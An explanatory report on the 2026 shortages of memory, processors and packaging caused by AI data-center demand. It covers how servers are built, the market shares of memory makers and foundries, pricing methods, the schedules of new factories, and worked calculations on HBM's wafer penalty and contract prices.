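# The chip shortages of April 2026: how AI demand strained the supply of memory, processors and advanced packaging

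## How the chips in AI servers are made, bought and priced

The chip shortages of 2026 were linked shortages of computer parts that arose as companies built data centers for artificial intelligence. A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that run websites, company software and AI models. From late 2025 the companies building AI data centers ordered memory chips, processors and advanced manufacturing capacity faster than suppliers could deliver them. Several reports in April 2026 estimated the size of the gap, including one in Nikkei Asia that said memory makers could meet about 60% of demand. Makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers use many of the same factories, so they paid more for parts and waited longer to get them.

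### Inside one AI server

Accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI, handle most of the work in an AI server. An accelerator can be a graphics processor (GPU) or a chip that one company has designed for its own use (an ASIC). A general server runs on CPUs alone.

The GB300 NVL72, an AI server from the American chip designer NVIDIA, fills a whole rack, a metal cabinet taller than most people. NVIDIA lists 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs for it. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, these processors sit in 18 trays, each holding four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays hold switch chips that link every GPU to every other, so all 72 can work as one machine.

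Memory speed limits how fast a GPU can work. Each GPU uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips. DRAM is working memory, which holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. Stacking the chips and placing them next to the GPU lets data move very fast between the memory and the GPU. Each GPU in the GB300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which comes to about 20 terabytes for the rack.

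The CPUs are general-purpose processors that keep the accelerators supplied with work. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that the CPUs in NVIDIA's next rack will schedule jobs, route data and run the control software for AI agents. CPUs use conventional DRAM, which means every kind of DRAM except HBM. The GB300 rack has 17 terabytes of a low-power type that is also used in phones, enough for about 1,400 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

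This second pool of memory is growing quickly. NVIDIA's successor rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same number of GPUs and CPUs and the same 288 gigabytes of HBM per GPU, but it can hold up to 54 terabytes of CPU memory. A buyer who replaces the older rack with this one may therefore need three times as much conventional DRAM.

The remaining parts get less attention, though a server cannot run without them:

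- Solid-state drives store data on NAND flash, a memory that keeps its contents without power. NVIDIA's design has five drives in a tray. Lenovo sells a version with room for nine.
- Power chips bring the supply down to the low voltages that processors use and hold it steady. The full rack can draw 142 kilowatts.
- A management controller lets technicians monitor and restart a machine from a distance, even when its main processor is off.
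- Printed circuit boards carry the signals and the current between all of these.

An AI cluster also needs some general servers. NVIDIA's reference design adds 12 to manage the system, and in one version each has two Intel CPUs and 512 gigabytes of conventional DRAM.

### Who makes the parts

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the first quarter of 2026 they took 38.5%, 28.8% and 22.4% of DRAM revenue, or 89.7% together. These figures come from *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) by DRAMeXchange, the memory division of the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. By the third quarter their combined share had fallen to 87.1%, going by the shares in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The next largest maker is CXMT of China, with about 9%. Because these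 are shares of revenue, a company can gain share by raising its prices faster than its rivals, without making more memory.

NVIDIA and AMD design processors but don't own factories to make them. They hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, which is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan for advanced chips. DRAMeXchange put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72% in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts it at 75% in the third quarter, with Samsung second at 6.4%. Both figures for TSMC cover old and new technology. TSMC also joins accelerators to their HBM stacks in a single package, using a method it calls CoWoS.

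Intel both designs and manufactures many of its processors. TechInsights, a firm that analyzes chips, notes in its *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) that Intel and Samsung each brought a chip of the newest generation to market in the first quarter of 2026, while the first from TSMC was not due until the third. TechInsights still describes TSMC as dominant in leading-edge production. A capacity shortage at TSMC therefore affects both NVIDIA and AMD, while Intel can run short for separate reasons.

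### Wafers, generations and yield

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Machines build the circuits layer by layer, which takes months. Workers then test the wafer, cut it into separate chips and package them. The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month.

Names such as 3nm and 2nm refer to generations of chipmaking technology. They once corresponded roughly to a measured length on the chip, but no longer do. A newer generation fits more circuitry into the same area. Memory makers have their own generations, and a newer one yields more bits from each wafer. Power chips and management controllers come from much older production lines, which can also run out of capacity.

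Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer holds 500 chips and 400 pass their tests, the yield is 80%. A factory's output follows from a simple product:

working chips per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield

A manufacturer that wants to sell more has to raise one of the three. DRAMeXchange expected memory makers to rely mainly on moving to newer generations in 2026, because new cleanrooms take time to build and existing ones could handle few more wafers. A cleanroom is the hall where the machines stand, and its air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

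A new factory takes years because most of the work has to happen in order. The company puts up the building and its cleanroom, installs machines that often have to be ordered well ahead, and runs trial wafers until the yield is high enough to be profitable. Large customers then test the chips before they commit to them. In March 2026, S&P Global's *Electronics Supply Chain Outlook* (2026) expected the new investment in memory to add significant volume only from 2027. Counterpoint Research was more cautious in November, expecting most of the major new factories to start production in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings. Memory makers also have reason to expand slowly. They cut production in the slump of 2022–2023, and a factory they order at the top of a boom may open during the next slump.

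### How buyers pay, and how long they wait

Large buyers negotiate a contract price with memory makers, usually each quarter. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* defines this as the agreed price for a specific amount of memory over a specific future period. Smaller buyers use the spot market, where traders and memory module makers sell for immediate delivery. DRAMeXchange estimates that only 5–10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market, though the estimate is probably some years old.

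Spot prices change several times a day, so they are an early sign of how tight supply is. They are normally above contract prices in a shortage and below them when sellers are clearing unwanted stock. On 4 March 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) reported that spot DRAM was more expensive than contract DRAM and that buyers were holding back until talks for the second quarter began. But a jump in spot prices raises the bill for only a small part of the world's memory, because most memory is sold at contract prices.

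TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that long-term agreements are becoming more common among large memory buyers. These agreements reserve a maker's output for one buyer for several quarters or years. By the fourth quarter of 2026, they capped the price of nearly half the memory volume customers were buying, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq.

This makes the published average prices harder to interpret. DRAMeXchange leaves out special deals between a maker and a few strategic customers, but TrendForce names the price caps as one reason contract prices are rising more slowly, so its averages must include at least some of the long-term volume. A particular cloud provider (a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which buys servers in bulk to run or rent out) could pay well above or below the average for memory, and outsiders cannot check.

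Most reports give price changes from one quarter to the next. These compound, so two 50% rises in a row leave a price 125% higher.

A shortage raises prices and also lengthens lead times, the wait between ordering a part and receiving it. TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026), published on 15 April, put the lead time for management controllers at 21–26 weeks, up from 11–16, and that for CPUs and circuit boards at nearly a year. A server cannot ship with a part missing, so the part that arrives last determines the delivery date, even if it is cheap. But lead times can overstate a shortage, because buyers who expect one tend to order early or place the same order with two suppliers, and orders then grow faster than actual need.

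### Where the figures come from

Most of the numbers in the April reports came from the market research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint Research and IDC, an American company best known for its counts of phone and PC shipments. Few came from official statistics. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper with a research arm, follows the island's electronics suppliers. Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei, relies heavily on unnamed industry sources.

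TrendForce has published the most about its methods. According to *Market Intelligence*, analysts at TrendForce's DRAMeXchange survey memory makers' output in detail and add data on wafers started, yields, inventories and investment plans. They also interview computer makers, traders and distributors. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* explains that they collect contract prices by asking PC makers what they paid and memory makers what they charged. The answers are confidential, so DRAMeXchange publishes only a high, a low and an average. It updates PC memory prices monthly and phone memory prices quarterly.

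An outsider cannot repeat such a survey, and the people who answer it have a stake in the result. A memory maker negotiating prices does better if its customers expect them to rise. Comparing estimates from different firms gives some protection. For the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce put DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion and Counterpoint put it at nearly $200 billion, and their market shares for the three big makers agree to within half a percentage point. Those makers publish quarterly accounts, which keeps the estimates close to the truth. Smaller companies' shares are harder to estimate. TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground* gave CXMT 7% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, while Counterpoint's November figures gave it 10% for the same quarter.

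Unlike those estimates, which describe past events, forecasts also depend on assumptions about what buyers will order and what factories will deliver, and they become less reliable the further ahead they extend. In February 2026 DRAMeXchange carried a forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 90–95% in the first quarter. The later survey found a similar rise of 93–98%, but the quarter was already half over when the forecast came out. TrendForce changed its forecast for industry server shipments in 2026 far more. In autumn 2025 it expected growth of around 4%, as I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* reported. It later raised that to nearly 20%, then lowered it to about 13% in April 2026.

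### From late 2025 to April 2026

- October 2025: OpenAI signs letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix to secure memory for its Stargate data centers.
- 26 November 2025: TrendForce (2025) forecasts a rise of 45–50% in conventional DRAM contract prices within one quarter.
- December 2025: Micron announces its exit from Crucial, its consumer memory brand.
- February 2026: TrendForce forecasts that contract prices will nearly double in the first quarter.
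- 4 March 2026: TrendForce reports spot prices above contract prices.
- 10 March 2026: S&P Global warns that new memory factories will bring little relief before 2027.
- 15 April 2026: TrendForce cuts its forecast for server shipments because parts are arriving too slowly.
- 18 April 2026: Nikkei Asia publishes its 60% estimate for memory.

During the pandemic chip shortage of 2020–2023, lockdowns, a fire at a Japanese chip plant and a winter storm in Texas interrupted production just as people working from home bought more PCs and carmakers tried to reinstate orders they had cancelled. Supply recovered as the disruptions passed, and by 2023 the shortage was mostly over. In 2026, by contrast, the factories were running, but their owners were giving priority to AI customers, who would pay more. Relief therefore has to come from additional output or weaker demand for AI.

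## Nikkei Asia's estimate that memory makers can meet 60% of demand

On 18 April 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that the memory shortage would probably continue until around 2027. Mujtaba, in *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027*, quotes the report as saying that the top American and South Korean suppliers were raising DRAM production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand". Nikkei also reported that the industry would have to expand production by 12% a year through 2027 to end the shortage, and that Counterpoint Research calculated current plans at 7.5%.

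Other outlets reported the estimate within days, but their accounts disagree. Chee (2026), in *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand*, wrote that memory makers would meet 60% of demand by the end of 2027. iClarified, in *Global Memory Shortage to Hit Smartphones and Macs Until 2027* (2026), reported that planned increases in output would cover about 60% of market demand. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, applied the figure to HBM alone.

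The sentence Mujtaba quotes counts against Maruccia's version, because it refers to all DRAM production, of which HBM is only one part. It also includes only American and South Korean suppliers, which leaves out China's CXMT, and it does not cover NAND flash.

The outlets also differ on the 12%, which iClarified gives as a yearly rate and Maruccia describes as a rise in annual output over two years. The yearly rate is more plausible, because if Counterpoint's 7.5% covered two years, output would be growing by less than 4% a year while every large maker was rushing to expand.

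### Where the 60% may come from

"About 60%" may be the planned growth as a share of the growth needed, rather than supply as a share of demand, since 7.5% is 62.5% of 12%. This is an inference from the published numbers. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 million chips this year and its customers will want 112 million next year. If it makes 107.5 million, it will cover 62.5% of the increase but 96% of total demand.

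Over two years the shortfall compounds. If supply matches demand at the start, and demand then grows by 12% a year while supply grows by 7.5%, the result is:

(1.075 / 1.12)² = 0.92

Supply would then meet 92% of demand at the end of 2027. Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumption | Supply as a share of demand after two years |
|---|---|
| Supply equals demand at the start; demand grows 12% a year, supply 7.5% | 92% |
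| Supply starts out short; growth of 12% a year would exactly close the gap | 92% |
| 12% and 7.5% are totals for the two years | 96% |
| Supply starts at 65% of demand; demand grows 12% a year, supply 7.5% | 60% |

Only the last row gives a true 60%, and it conflicts with the rest of the Nikkei report. Two years of growth at 12% raise supply by about 25%. If supply started at 65% of demand, it would have to grow by 54% to catch up, even if demand stopped growing. So if 12% a year is enough to end the shortage, supply cannot have started as low as 65%.

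It is also unclear what the two rates measure. iClarified applies the 12% to capacity, which factories count in wafers, while Chee and Maruccia write of production and output. Memory makers count their sales in bits, which can grow much faster than wafers when they move to a newer generation. According to Samsung Electronics' *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the company's DRAM shipments in bits rose by a low-teens percentage in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than the 7.5% Counterpoint gives for a whole year. Samsung is one company and shipments can include stock, but the 7.5% looks more like growth in wafer capacity than growth in bits. Zuhair, in *Samsung's Memory Production To See A "Measly" 5% Increase Despite Exploding Demand*, reported an expected rise of about 5% in Samsung's DRAM output, and it is unclear whether that figure measures wafers or bits either. The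 92% holds for both measures, provided that new generations add equally to the output of every wafer.

In an independent estimate, Lisa Lee, head of the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell, also expected a smaller shortage, of 5–6% for both DRAM and NAND flash, according to PhoneArena's *Think the memory crunch isn't affecting you?*. That is close to the 8% in the first row of the table and far below 40%. A shortage of that size can still raise prices sharply, because makers of servers and phones will pay a lot for the last few chips they need.

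### What customers asked for and what they got

The best evidence for a much larger gap comes from the memory makers' order books. On 30 April, twelve days after the Nikkei report, Samsung told analysts that it could fill a record-low share of demand, according to Seok in the Korean outlet Digital Today. Kim Jaejune, a Samsung memory executive, said that supply fell "far short of customer demand", according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). Kim added that, based on orders already received for 2027, the gap would be wider that year than in 2026.

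Samsung gave no percentage. Memory makers normally fill nearly all the orders they accept, so a record low could mean 90% as easily as 60%. The remark does show that supply was already behind orders in April, so the starting point in the table's first row is too optimistic.

In November, Kota Nosaka, president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were receiving about 50% of the DRAM they requested, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. If Nikkei's 60% was a share of orders filled, it was, if anything, slightly too high, at least for Micron.

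But requests can overstate need, just as lead times can. Seok reports that customers worried about the shortage were ordering for 2027 earlier than usual, and a customer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to ask for double. Demand also depends on price, and buyers want less memory at 2026 prices than they would at 2025 prices. In July, Samsung said that orders for phones and PCs had softened somewhat as their makers raised prices to cover the cost of memory.

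At least some of the orders reflect real demand, though. Samsung said in the same July call that it had signed five-year supply contracts with the five largest data center customers. The contracts require substantial advance payments, and companies rarely pay years ahead for memory they don't intend to use.

Sigmaintell's 5–6% is an estimate of the shortfall in the whole market, while Micron's 50% compares deliveries with requests, so both can be accurate. Nikkei's 60% could be a share of growth or a share of orders. Neither interpretation supports the claim that spread fastest in April, that 40% of the world's demand for memory would go unmet.

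### Why a new factory adds little at first

Reports about new memory factories often use "completion", "opening" and "start of operations" for different stages. These stages can be far apart, as they are at SK Hynix's first plant at Yongin, south of Seoul.

The plant was originally due to be finished in May 2027. heise's *More memory*, citing the South Korean newspaper Chosun, reported that pilot production could begin as early as February or March that year. By April 2026 the company was three months ahead of schedule, and Chee gave February 2027 as the completion date. That date still held on 16 November, when the Korean news report *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산* (이, 2026) said that builders had finished the frame of the first phase, that construction was more than 85% complete overall, and that the first cleanroom would open in February.

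According to the same report, however, the first production wafers are due in the fourth quarter of 2027, eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens. Installing equipment takes up much of that time. SK Hynix planned to begin the installation in the second quarter of 2027, according to a March article reproduced by SemiWiki (2026).

The first batch of machines will also fill only a small part of the building, for which SemiWiki describes six cleanroom phases. In July, SK Hynix began ordering equipment for about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (2026). Its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said on 28 October that the company would bring forward construction of its new plants, including Yongin and another called M17, but open their cleanrooms in stages (정 and 황, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*, 2026).

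Once the machines are running, low yield limits output. Engineers have to tune hundreds of steps to work together, and they learn whether a change worked only when the wafer is finished, often months later. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, cites this long learning period as one reason DRAM supply is so slow to respond to demand.

The limits on wafer volume and yield multiply. For example, if a factory opens with 20,000 wafers a month at a yield of 50% and will eventually run 100,000 at 80%, it starts at one-eighth of its eventual output.

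HBM adds another step. More DRAM capacity does not become more HBM, Seok notes, until the separate packaging lines are ready too.

Some of the delay is deliberate. Samsung said in July that it builds cleanrooms first and then installs equipment "flexibly depending on changes in demand conditions". An empty cleanroom costs far less than a full one, so this limits Samsung's exposure to a slump. Simon Woo of BofA Securities also told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers were adding capacity very carefully, with a focus on high-end memory for AI. KrASIA carried the article as *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*.

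Samsung says a new plant takes more than three years from the start of construction to the first wafers. A plant begun in late 2025, when AI orders surged, would therefore start producing around the end of 2028. Before then, nearly all new capacity has to come from plants that were already under way, upgrades to existing lines, or buildings that memory makers buy.

### SK Hynix: Cheongju, Icheon and the larger plan for Yongin

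SK Hynix's M15X plant at Cheongju could add supply soonest, and it had opened before the Nikkei report. SK Hynix brought forward the start of the plant's first cleanroom to February 2026, according to TrendForce, and the opening of the next from April to March, according to Financial News (2026). SemiWiki put the plant's capacity at 10,000 wafers a month in 2025 and expected SK Hynix to add up to 70,000 more during 2026, more than three times the first installation at Yongin.

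Buyers of ordinary memory will get less from the plant than the wafer count suggests. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, expected the plant to make HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. HBM4 takes more wafer area per gigabyte than conventional DRAM.

SK Hynix is also upgrading existing lines. At Icheon, it planned to add 140,000 wafers a month of its 1c generation of DRAM to the 20,000 it was making, according to Wccftech, citing the Korean newspaper Hankyung. The eightfold rise applies only to that generation, and most of the added wafers replace older ones at the same site. The gain comes from the extra bits on each wafer. Wccftech lists graphics memory and a low-power type for AI servers as the main products, so at least part of this capacity goes to conventional DRAM.

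The company's long-range plans are much bigger. On 29 June it said it would spend 1,100 trillion won, about $710 billion, at three South Korean sites over the coming decades and finish the Yongin cluster 12 years sooner than planned. Wang reported in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026) that the company expected even this expansion to fall short of AI demand. The announcement will have almost no effect on supply in 2027, which depends on the first phase of the first plant.

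### Samsung: Pyeongtaek

Samsung's next memory plant is the fourth on its Pyeongtaek campus. heise reported that the company had moved up the plant's completion from the first quarter of 2027 to the fourth quarter of 2026. According to Chee's summary, Nikkei also reported in April that Samsung would finish the plant in 2026, but that mass production would begin only in "2027 or later". A fifth plant would not start before 2028.

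The Korean trade press has been more optimistic about the fourth plant. According to Borecraft's *Samsung's P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), a blog post that collects those reports, Samsung aimed to produce 100,000–120,000 wafers a month of 1c DRAM there by the first quarter of 2027. That is five or six times the initial capacity at Yongin, and several months earlier. Samsung would have to fill the plant with machines within about three months of its completion, which is hard to reconcile with Nikkei's date unless it equips some halls while builders finish others. Borecraft adds that Samsung was shifting the plant toward HBM, which would leave less capacity for phone and PC memory.

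Samsung's capital spending rose by 5.5 trillion won from the previous quarter to 16.8 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, and the company named the new Pyeongtaek plant as one reason. But Kim told analysts on the same call that the industry's supply was unlikely to increase significantly through 2028.

Not every outside analyst agrees. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* also forecasts little growth in supply in 2026, but sharp additions to capacity in 2027 and 2028. Samsung knows its own schedule better than any outsider. But it was negotiating five-year contracts at the time, and customers sign those more readily if they expect the shortage to last. Its forecast for the whole industry therefore deserves less weight than its reports on its own plants.

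### Micron: Taiwan, Idaho, New York and Hiroshima

In January 2026, Micron completed its purchase of a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the foundry company Powerchip, according to Financial News. TrendForce put the price at roughly $2 billion. Micron still has to install memory equipment and raise its yield, but buying the factory avoids the years it would take to build a new shell and cleanroom.

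In Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last*, Micron marketing executive Christopher Moore said the company had broken ground on its first new Idaho plant three years earlier. He said the plant would come online in mid-2027, with meaningful output only later. According to Wccftech's *Memory Makers Rush to Build New Facilities*, both Idaho plants will reach full output by the second half of 2027. Moore's account is more credible, because Wccftech's schedule would leave almost no time between opening and full production. Wccftech also reports that all four plants planned for New York will be running in 2045.

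In Japan, Micron expects to move equipment into a new Hiroshima factory in the second half of 2028 and then raise production in phases, according to EconoTimes. By late November, Micron had already sold about 75% of its 2027 production capacity and was discussing allocations for 2028. Buyers without contracts are competing for the remaining quarter, and a new plant that opens late in 2027 will add little to it.

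### CXMT and YMTC in China

Chinese makers are also expanding, though the available figures are rough. In April, Mujtaba reported that CXMT and YMTC were working on three new plants that would together double the companies' output. One was already starting up, and the other two were due later in 2026. Mujtaba did not specify which company owns which plant, and because YMTC is known mainly for NAND flash, some of the new capacity may not ease the DRAM shortage.

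If CXMT alone doubled its output, and if its share of bits is similar to its share of revenue, world supply would rise by about 9%. That is more than the annual growth Counterpoint counted in current plans, and about as much as the 8% gap that Nikkei's growth rates imply for the end of 2027. CXMT is unlikely to double its output by then, since plants that open in late 2026 will start as slowly as those in South Korea. But any memory it adds would come on top of Nikkei's 60%, which covers only American and South Korean suppliers.

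## How memory for AI displaced ordinary memory and raised prices

Because new factories add little at first, memory makers met most of the AI demand of 2026 with wafers from existing factories. HBM took a growing share of those wafers, and each wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of HBM than of conventional DRAM. Cloud providers also bought more conventional DRAM for their servers, while the big makers phased out older types. Contract prices roughly tripled in the first half of the year.

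### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes more silicon

HBM and conventional DRAM start on the same wafers, so a wafer used for one can't be used for the other. HBM chips are larger because they have to move data faster. One chip of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, against about 8 for a chip of DDR5, the current generation of DRAM for PCs and servers. To reach that speed, HBM stores data in more banks, which are blocks of memory cells that can work in parallel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, an HBM4 chip has 256 banks, while a DDR5 chip has 32. The extra banks need more wiring for data and power, and each HBM chip also needs room for the vertical connections that run through the stack.

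Stacking then wastes some of the chips. Suppose a stack has 12 layers and each layer has a 99% chance of coming through the bonding intact. The chance that the whole stack works is:

0.99¹² = 0.89

If each layer in a 12-layer memory stack has a 99% chance of being good, about 11% of stacks fail, because one bad layer can ruin the other 11. At 98% per layer, more than a fifth fail. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why taller stacks are harder to make at a profit.

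In December 2025, Micron said in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 was 3 to 1 and rises with each generation. Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said in May that HBM needed more than three times the wafer capacity per bit, according to Otto (2026), in *Micron*. In August, Micron HBM designer Raghu Sreeramaneni also put the figure at about three and said the gap was "definitely not getting better", Tom's Hardware reported. A December 2025 TrendForce article gave a higher figure of four for HBM, and 1.7 for GDDR7, the newest memory for graphics cards.

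TrendForce's own estimates allow a rough check. DRAMeXchange expected HBM to take 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but to supply only 9% of the bits. Conventional DRAM would then get 78% of the wafers and supply 91% of the bits, so the ratio of wafers per bit is:

(22 / 9) ÷ (78 / 91) = 2.9

The same calculation gives 2.5 for 2025. Both results are probably a little low, because the average for conventional wafers includes older types of memory, which have fewer bits per wafer than DDR5. Three is therefore a reasonable figure for 2026, though it may be too low for HBM4.

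### Moving 10% of a factory's wafers to HBM

A hypothetical factory makes 100,000 wafers of conventional DRAM a month, and each wafer yields 3 terabytes of working memory. At a ratio of 3 to 1, an HBM wafer yields 1 terabyte. The factory then switches 10,000 of its monthly wafers to HBM.

| Monthly output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 300,000 terabytes | 270,000 terabytes |
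| HBM | 0 | 10,000 terabytes |
| Total | 300,000 terabytes | 280,000 terabytes |

The factory loses 30,000 terabytes of conventional DRAM, enough for 2.5 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. It gains enough HBM for about 480 NVIDIA GB300 racks. Its total output falls by 6.7%, or by 7.5% if the ratio is 4 to 1.

The factor of three compares the gigabytes of conventional DRAM lost with the gigabytes of HBM gained. Moving 10% of conventional DRAM wafers to HBM removes 10% of the conventional DRAM. Some accounts misapply the factor. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) says that redirected capacity removes roughly three times that amount from the supply for PCs and phones, and the Chinese report *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) makes a similar claim.

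By this estimate, the shift to HBM reduced the supply of conventional DRAM less in 2026 than many reports suggest. DRAMeXchange put HBM's share of wafers at 18% at the end of 2025, so a rise to 22% diverts about 5% of the wafers used for conventional DRAM. 卜 quotes Kim Taewoo, a Samsung executive, as expecting HBM's share to rise from about 20% to nearly 30% in 2027, which would divert about 12% of conventional DRAM's wafers.

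Total DRAM output grew slowly in 2026. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to rise by about 20% in 2026, but Counterpoint found that they rose only about 4% year on year in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If HBM's share of bits rose from 8% to 9%, as DRAMeXchange estimated, the supply of conventional DRAM grew by about 3% from a year earlier. PC and phone makers ran short because other customers were buying much more conventional DRAM.

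### Servers compete for conventional DRAM

Those other customers were mainly cloud providers. In the worked example, the 480 racks also need about 8,000 terabytes of conventional DRAM for their CPUs. The same number of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks, fitted with as much of this memory as they can hold, would need nearly 26,000 terabytes. That is almost as much conventional DRAM as the factory gave up to make the HBM.

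General servers added to the demand for memory. In June, DRAMeXchange reported that cloud providers were shifting their priorities from AI servers to general servers as they moved from training AI models to running them. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on CPUs. General servers use RDIMMs, plug-in memory modules made from conventional DRAM. After signing multi-year agreements, North American cloud providers ordered more of these modules, and TrendForce named the extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter, according to Evertiq.

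Cloud providers also pushed up prices for other buyers. DRAMeXchange describes them as more willing to accept increases, so other customers had to match their prices or lose their allocation. Phone makers with thin margins were bidding against companies that would lose far more from an idle data center than from paying extra for memory.

By early 2026 the demand had become strong enough to reverse the usual incentive to make HBM instead of ordinary memory. HBM yields about a third as many bits per wafer as DDR5, so it has to sell for about three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. DRAMeXchange reported that HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, but expected this to fall to one to two times as much by the end of 2026. At twice the price per bit, an HBM wafer earns about two-thirds as much as a DDR5 wafer. TrendForce calculated that HBM revenue per wafer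 had already fallen below that of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules in the first quarter, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*.

HBM prices could not follow quickly, because buyers and makers tend to fix them well in advance. By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. In July, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly keeping the HBM volumes they had promised but putting spare and flexible capacity into server DDR5 and other conventional memory (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). This did little for PC makers, because the extra output went to servers first. But it gave the two memory makers more leverage in talks over HBM for 2027, because they could threaten to make DDR5 instead.

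### The retreat from older memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also cut production of older types of memory, especially DDR4, the generation before DDR5. Many cheaper PCs, televisions, routers and industrial machines still use DDR4, and their makers cannot switch to DDR5 without a different memory controller and often a new circuit board.

TrendForce's *Memory Giants' HBM Focus Could Limit DRAM Growth Through 2026* (2025) reported that by October 2025 the big makers' move to HBM and newer generations of DRAM was already tightening the supply of DDR4. Two smaller Taiwanese makers, Nanya and Winbond, increased output but could not replace all of the lost supply. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that demand for DRAM in televisions and set-top boxes was weak, yet prices kept rising because the big makers were cutting output faster than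 the Taiwanese companies could add it. Nanya's quarterly revenue rose from $1.55 billion in the first quarter to nearly $4.18 billion in the third.

Graphics memory followed a similar course. In October, some PC brands were considering a return to the older GDDR6 to save money, but suppliers were already leaving that market, according to the Taiwanese report *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026).

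Many solid-state drives use a small amount of DRAM to track where data sits on the NAND flash, so the DRAM shortage also affected storage. In July DRAMeXchange reported that the shortage was limiting the supply of small, fast drives for data centers.

The withdrawal from older memory was partial. Micron was investing in its plant at Manassas, Virginia, to keep supplying DDR4 and an older low-power type to carmakers and industrial customers.

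### Contract prices through 2026

TrendForce sharply raised its forecasts for first-quarter memory prices within a month. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported the first forecasts on 5 January, and TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) replaced them on 2 February. The table shows price changes from the previous quarter and separates forecasts from later findings.

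| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM: forecast | Conventional DRAM: later finding | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +55–60% (January), +90–95% (February) | +93–98% | Forecast +33–38% (January), +55–60% (February) |
| Second | +58–63% (June) | "Sharp rises", no percentage | No contract figure; revenue of the top five makers up 77% |
| Third | +13–18% (July) | +13–18% (October estimate) | Forecast +10–15% (July); October estimate probably +13–18% |
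| Fourth | +10–15% (October, unchanged on 1 December) | Quarter not over | Forecast +15–20% (October), +8–13% (November) |

Firm figures for how much DRAM prices actually rose exist only for the first quarter. The 58–63% figure for the second quarter began as a forecast, though many articles quote it as the actual rise. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* gives no percentage for prices, but its other figures suggest the forecast was about right, because revenue rose by 59.5% while shipments in bits grew only modestly.

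The third-quarter figures come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), which labels them as estimates. It gives the NAND flash figure as "18~13%", presumably a misprint for 13–18%. The second-quarter revenue figure for NAND flash comes from DRAMeXchange's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026). Revenue also depends on the volume sold, so this figure is only a loose guide to prices.

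The forecasts for the first two quarters compound to a price 3.0 to 3.2 times the starting level:

1.90 × 1.58 = 3.0 and 1.95 × 1.63 = 3.2

With the first-quarter outcome in place of the forecast, and with the figures for the second half of the year, the result for the fourth quarter is:

1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 × 1.10 = 3.8 and 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18 × 1.15 = 4.4

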